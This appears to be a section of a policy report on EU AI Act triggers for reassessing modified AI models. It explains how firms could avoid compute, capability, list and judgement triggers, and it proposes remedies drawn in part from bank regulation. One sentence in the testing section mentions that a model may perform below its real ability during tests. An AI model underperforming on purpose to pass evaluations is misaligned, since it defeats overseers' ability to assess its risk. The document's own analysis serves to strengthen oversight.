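The experiment would need two additions to answer the question about risk. In the fourth step, researchers should also measure dangerous capabilities, refusals and resistance to attack, because Snowdon shows how much these can change while average capability stays the same. In the second step, they should vary the kind of data separately from the amount. Otherwise they might find that compute predicts the effect of training on legal documents and wrongly apply the result to training on insecure code.

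Suppose researchers fine-tuned one model on four kinds of data, using 0.01%, 1% and 33% of its original training compute for each. The four largest runs would together use about 1.3 times the original compute, which is realistic for a small model but not for a frontier one. The eight smaller runs would together use only about 4%. They also matter most to the dispute, since nearly everyone agrees that a modification using a third of the original compute deserves a reassessment.

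If the effects in those eight runs depended mainly on compute, the Commission could keep its approach and consider a lower threshold. If they depended mainly on the data, no compute threshold would reliably separate dangerous small modifications from harmless ones, and modifiers would have to run at least a short safety test on the finished model.

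## How each trigger can be avoided, and what would close the gap

Even if experiments found a measure that predicts risk well, a developer might be able to keep that measure low without making its modification any safer. It could do this legally, and even without intending to avoid a review. For example, a firm may split a training run because it could only book chips for a week at a time, and the model is just as risky as if the firm had split the run to stay under a threshold. Anyone designing a rule therefore needs to know how difficult or expensive each way around it is, and who would notice.

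### What the Commission doesn't count

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to count training compute. For a model with systemic risk, a firm counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters.

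The cumulative count is strict in places. If a firm uses a model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it must count the compute that trained each of them. But it can leave out the compute used for:

- training the teacher model in distillation
- generating synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written, if the data is publicly accessible
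- training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning
- evaluations, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it.

Leaving out evaluations is sensible, because counting them would penalise a firm for testing its model. The Commission also has a practical reason for leaving out public synthetic data, which may look the same as other public text. But this exclusion lets a firm lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

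Suppose a developer trained an original model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside firm then uses a larger model, with 500 billion parameters, to generate 3 trillion tokens of training data. Generating the data takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the original model on this data uses another 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 37% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold. If the firm posts the data on a public website, only the training counts and the figure falls to 20%, although the modified model is the same either way. Publishing lets competitors use the data too, but a firm facing a month of tests might accept that.

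Under the narrower count, a firm that modified a model without systemic risk in the same way would count 20% whether or not it published anything. In reinforcement learning, the firm might also argue that the long attempts a model writes before each update don't "directly" contribute to the update, which could remove much of the compute from the count. This matters less for safety, because the one-third rule leads to a full reassessment only for models with systemic risk.

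The exclusion for teacher models, whose answers another model is trained to imitate, is probably the most important one. A firm that merges a powerful model's weights into its own must count the compute used to train the powerful model. If it instead trains its model to imitate the powerful model's answers, it doesn't have to count that compute, even though its model may pick up many of the same abilities.

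### Correcting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose correcting compute counts for several techniques that save training compute. Their proposal concerns the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, but a regulator could correct the count of compute used in a modification the same way.

| Technique | Estimated saving | Proposed correction for the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
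| Distillation and similar reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Lower the threshold to 10^24, or cover every model whose teacher is above the threshold |
| Expansion (adding untrained parameters to a trained model) | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Much more inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

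With a tenfold correction, a distillation that used 5% of the original compute would count as 50%, enough to meet the one-third threshold. But tenfold is an upper estimate. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which implies a correction of only 2.5 times. The same distillation would then count as 12.5% and would not meet the threshold.

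A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring reassessment whenever a modifier deliberately trains a model on the answers of a more capable teacher model, because nobody would have to estimate the saving. The rule could still miss a teacher that a developer keeps secret. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell only a smaller student. Regulators would catch this only if they also checked models that the company uses internally.

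Pistillo and Villalobos have doubts about their own correction for inference. Using more compute for every answer is expensive, so developers may not find it a worthwhile way to evade the rules, and regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. Adding higher token limits to a list of changes that require reassessment seems simpler than converting them into hypothetical training compute.

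### When 30% could mean 56%

The Commission's 30% error margin applies to both of the estimates that a modifier compares. If a firm reports that its modification used 30% of the original compute, the modification may really have used 30% more than reported and the original 30% less:

true ratio = (0.30 × 1.3) / (1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

The firm would then be well over the threshold while reporting a figure below it. Errors in the other direction would put the true ratio at 16%. The margin is meant to allow for honest uncertainty, and a firm that knows its estimate is too low isn't using its best judgement. But the European Commission lets firms choose any estimation method, so a firm could calculate the figure in several ways and report the lowest.

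The regulator could require firms to use the same method for both estimates where possible. In ordinary fine-tuning, a firm that knows both token counts can calculate the ratio almost exactly. Where a firm can't, the true ratio could, in the worst case, be above a third whenever the reported ratio is above 18%. The regulator could therefore require firms reporting between 18% and 33% to submit their calculations. The Commission already expects firms to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

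A firm could also report a false number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The best check available now is the billing data that cloud companies already keep, including the type of chip and the hours used. This data doesn't cover firms that own their chips, and no single cloud company sees all of a run that is spread across several providers.

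Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against firms that disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. So for the next few years, an inspector would have to rely mostly on bills and company records.

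### Three modifications of 30%

A firm can also report every number truthfully and split the work. Suppose it modifies a model three times, each time using 30% of the compute that trained the original:

| Modification | Share of the original's compute | Share of all compute in the model it started from | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 90% |

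The finished model has had 90% more training than the original. That is nearly three times the threshold, but no single modification crosses it. If the firm treats each new version as the "original" for the next step, the later steps look even smaller.

The European Commission's guidelines don't specify whether to add successive modifications together. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", which a firm could take to mean each training run separately. The Commission could reply that the compute figure is only an indicator, but a firm shouldn't have to guess. The Commission could state in the guidelines that a modifier must add up all its training compute since the last full assessment. If two modifications were each below the threshold but together exceeded it, the second would then trigger a reassessment.

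Three separate firms are a harder case. Suppose the first adds training equal to 30% of the original compute and publishes the result, then the second and third each add the same amount to the previous firm's version. None has used more than a third of the original compute. If the firms are contractors for one company, the solution is fairly clear. When a company has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it, the Commission already treats that company as the provider. It could also count the contractors' training as the company's own.

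If the firms are independent, a regulator could require each one to publish a running total of added compute with the model. The second firm would take the total past a third and become responsible for the reassessment. This rule would be unfair to a firm that made a tiny safety fix to a model already at 33%, and Microsoft made a similar complaint about the April 2025 draft. The regulator could exempt any firm that adds less than 5%, while still counting its compute towards the total that the next firm inherits. Seven firms adding 4.9% each could still exceed a third without triggering a reassessment, but that would take much more coordination than splitting a training run among three.

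Record-keeping would be the main difficulty. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, at the end of 2024. Many of the people who made them probably kept no record of how much compute they used. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring running totals of compute only for modified versions of models with systemic risk.

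### How bank regulators prevent splitting

EU bank regulators faced this problem more than a decade ago. A bank can get permission to use its own statistical models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default. These estimates determine its risk-weighted exposure, roughly the value of its loans adjusted for risk. A lower figure means the bank needs less capital to cover losses, so it has a reason to change its models to make its loans look safer.

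Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), the supervisor's role depends on the size and kind of change:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole bank's risk-weighted exposure by 1.5% | Get approval first |
| Cuts the exposure that the model covers by 15% or more | Get approval first |
| Cuts the exposure that the model covers by at least 5% | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
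| Any smaller change that isn't on a list | Report it afterwards, at least once a year |

The regulation also lists kinds of change that need approval or notice whatever their effect on the numbers. Under its rules, a material change "shall not be split into several changes or extensions of lower materiality", and a bank unsure which category applies must choose the stricter one.

The notice requirement makes the ban on splitting easier to enforce. If a bank splits a change that would cut a model's exposure by 17% into three steps that each cut 6%, no step reaches 15%. But each is above 5%, so the supervisor would hear about all three in advance and could see that they belong together. The EU's one-third rule has no lower threshold for notice. A modifier at 30% has nothing to report, so the AI Office might never learn about the first modification and so couldn't connect it to the second.

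The 2014 regulation doesn't define what counts as one change. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026), a draft amendment, would treat modifications of the same nature as one change. It would do the same for different modifications that a bank makes at the same time. For example, a bank that introduces a new way of valuing collateral for some types of property and later extends it to others would have made one change. A bank could still split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only if it notified the supervisor of its plan.

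The draft keeps the 1.5% and 15% thresholds. The EBA's tracking page, *Regulatory Technical Standards on conditions for assessing materiality of extensions and changes*, lists the draft as not yet applicable, so the 2014 regulation still governs credit-risk models. Separate rules for market-risk models have applied since November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025).

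An AI regulator could copy much of this. Three rounds of fine-tuning on hacking exercises would count as one modification because they are of the same nature. A modifier would notify the regulator at, say, 10% of the original compute and carry out a full reassessment at a third.

The comparison with banks has limits. A bank can run its old and new models on the same loans and calculate the effect in euros, but nobody can calculate the risk of an AI model so directly. A bank's supervisor also deals with one known institution, while an AI model can pass through a chain of strangers who download each other's work.

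The banking rules also show what happens when a trigger fires too often. The EBA found that requests to approve material changes had strained supervisors, delayed improvements to banks' models and left less time to investigate emerging risks. The draft would therefore require approval for fewer kinds of change and rely more on how much a change affects capital. The most fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, would still need approval whatever their effect on capital.

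### Tests that find too little

A firm can avoid a capability trigger by testing badly. In AISI's illustration of token budgets, a model succeeds at 30% of hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt and about 18% with 10 million. Suppose a modification raises both figures by ten percentage points. If the firm tested the original with 50 million tokens and the new version with 10 million, it would record a fall from 30% to about 28%. Testing both versions with the same budget would reveal the improvement.

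The choice of benchmark can hide just as much improvement, for instance if a developer screens an update only on a test that its models already pass every time. A model may also perform below its real ability during a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

A regulator can fix part of this by making firms choose their tests, token budgets and tools before they start the modification, and use the same ones for both versions. Capability tests will still need to change as models improve, and AI developers could report those changes under the same rule the EBA draft sets for banks. A bank that makes its own checks on a model clearly more lenient, for instance by dropping a test without replacing it, must notify the supervisor beforehand. If it makes them stricter, it can report the change afterwards.

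Outside testers are the stronger remedy, because they have less reason to want a low score. They don't need to repeat every screen. Suppose a provider releases twelve updates a year and doesn't test three of them rigorously enough. An outsider who repeated the tests on three updates chosen at random would have a 62% chance of picking at least one of the poorly tested ones. The provider wouldn't know which updates the outsider would choose, so it would have a reason to test them all properly. Under the Code, however, a provider can skip outside evaluation if its own comparison indicates that a model is "similarly safe or safer", so there may be no outside check when that comparison is wrong.

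Safety margins help with mistakes that nobody catches. If a firm believes that a model becomes dangerous at a 40% success rate, and that weak testing could understate the rate by ten points, it should reassess at 30%. Margins lead to more needless reviews, and the right size depends on how good the testers are. A firm that has its tests independently repeated could reasonably use a smaller margin.

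### "Not a frontier model"

When a rule depends on the type of release or change, the developer's choice of words can matter a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). But the new models scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks and accepted about a million tokens of input (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025).

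When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also defended the missing report by saying that the model didn't introduce new modalities or new ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a news report. That may be true, and the missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests. However, a capability trigger based on coding would probably have fired, and OpenAI defended its decision partly by the standard of a different trigger, a list of changes. A developer that can choose its trigger after building the model can usually find one that hasn't fired. It should have to commit to its triggers in advance and reassess if any of them fires.

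Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 raised a similar problem. The company first released the model publicly as a "preview" and published a six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). British lawmakers argued in an open letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" didn't remove Google's safety obligations. Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

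A rule can prevent this dispute if it depends on who has access to the model rather than what the developer calls it. The European Commission already does this when it decides whether a model is on the market. A provider can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a chatbot or a download, even free of charge. A similar rule for updates would treat a preview open to millions of people as a release.

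Developers can also avoid a list by leaving customers to add the tools. A provider might let customers connect their own browser through an interface instead of building one into its model. The list should therefore include the interface, and the provider should test the model with the tools customers are most likely to connect. It could also check its usage records every month for new kinds of tool. Checking records wouldn't work for open-weight models, because their providers can't see what people connect.

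### Reasons, reopening and fines

A trigger that relies on the developer's judgement is the easiest to avoid, because the developer only has to persuade itself that a change is harmless. It may do so in good faith. The people deciding often want to release the update, and a full reassessment would delay it by a month.

Requiring written reasons makes this harder. Before release, the developer should record what it changed, how the change might raise the risk, what evidence it looked at and why it decided against a reassessment. Someone outside the product team should sign the record. The EBA proposes something similar for banks, where internal validation staff would check how each change was classified. A supervisor who receives prior notice also has two months to object and treat the change as material.

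A regulator also needs to be able to reopen a decision when new facts appear. The European Commission has this power when it has accepted a provider's argument that a model doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The same condition could apply to a decision not to reassess a modified model.

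Penalties matter most when detection is likely. Suppose a month's delay would cost a firm €5 million, and the firm thinks the regulator would catch it one time in ten. The fine would have to exceed €50 million for avoidance to lose money on average. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches that level only for firms with turnover above about €1.7 billion. For firms with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. If the regulator caught one firm in three, even a €15 million fine would roughly cancel the gain. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, which could hurt the provider much more than a fine. Companies that build on a model can help with detection, because the Act lets them lodge complaints against its provider.

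### Waiting until after the review

A developer can't easily avoid a review on a fixed date, but it can choose what to release before and after. If reviews happen every six months, a developer could hold back its riskiest update until the day after a review, then sell it for six months before the next one. A regulator could discourage this by adding occasional surprise reviews. It should also watch for repeated use of the Code's exception for providers that are about to release a more capable model, since a planned launch can be delayed.

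A group of companies could avoid a company-level threshold by dividing its work. If it spends $1.2 billion a year on AI development, for example, it could split that between two subsidiaries and keep each below a $1 billion threshold. Counting spending and revenue across the whole group, as tax and competition authorities often do, would close this gap. The group could still escape a review by actually spending less, but it would have to give up a lot of development work.

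### Ranking the triggers

The ranking below runs from hardest to easiest to avoid, and assumes that regulators have adopted none of the remedies.

| Trigger | Cheapest way to avoid it | Cost to the developer | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or company review | Release just after a review | Low, but it only delays the review | High |
| Listed kinds of change | Relabel the change or let customers add the tool | Moderate | High for visible features, low for customers' tools |
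| Share of training compute | Split the training or use an exclusion | Low | Moderate |
| Measured capability | Test with little effort | Very low | Low |
| Judgement about safety | Write a favourable explanation | Almost nothing | Low until something goes wrong |

Calendar review is the hardest trigger to avoid because a missed date is obvious, and good timing delays a reassessment by a few months at most. Lists are the next hardest because a developer usually has to give up a feature, or make it less convenient, to stay off the list. Customers and competitors can also see most of the features a developer adds.

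Compute is in the middle. Splitting a run takes little more than planning, but large training runs leave bills and records that an inspector could find later. Weak testing leaves much less evidence and can look like inexperience. Judgement is last because an inspector may have nothing to compare it with. Two experts can honestly disagree about whether a change could raise the risk, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer chose the convenient answer on purpose.

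The remedies would change this order. If regulators added up the compute used in successive modifications and checked the total against cloud bills, a compute trigger could become harder to avoid than a list. Capability tests would gain the most from outside testers, because a developer would then have to mislead someone who can run the model independently. Judgement would probably still rank last even with written reasons, although investigators could examine those reasons after an accident.
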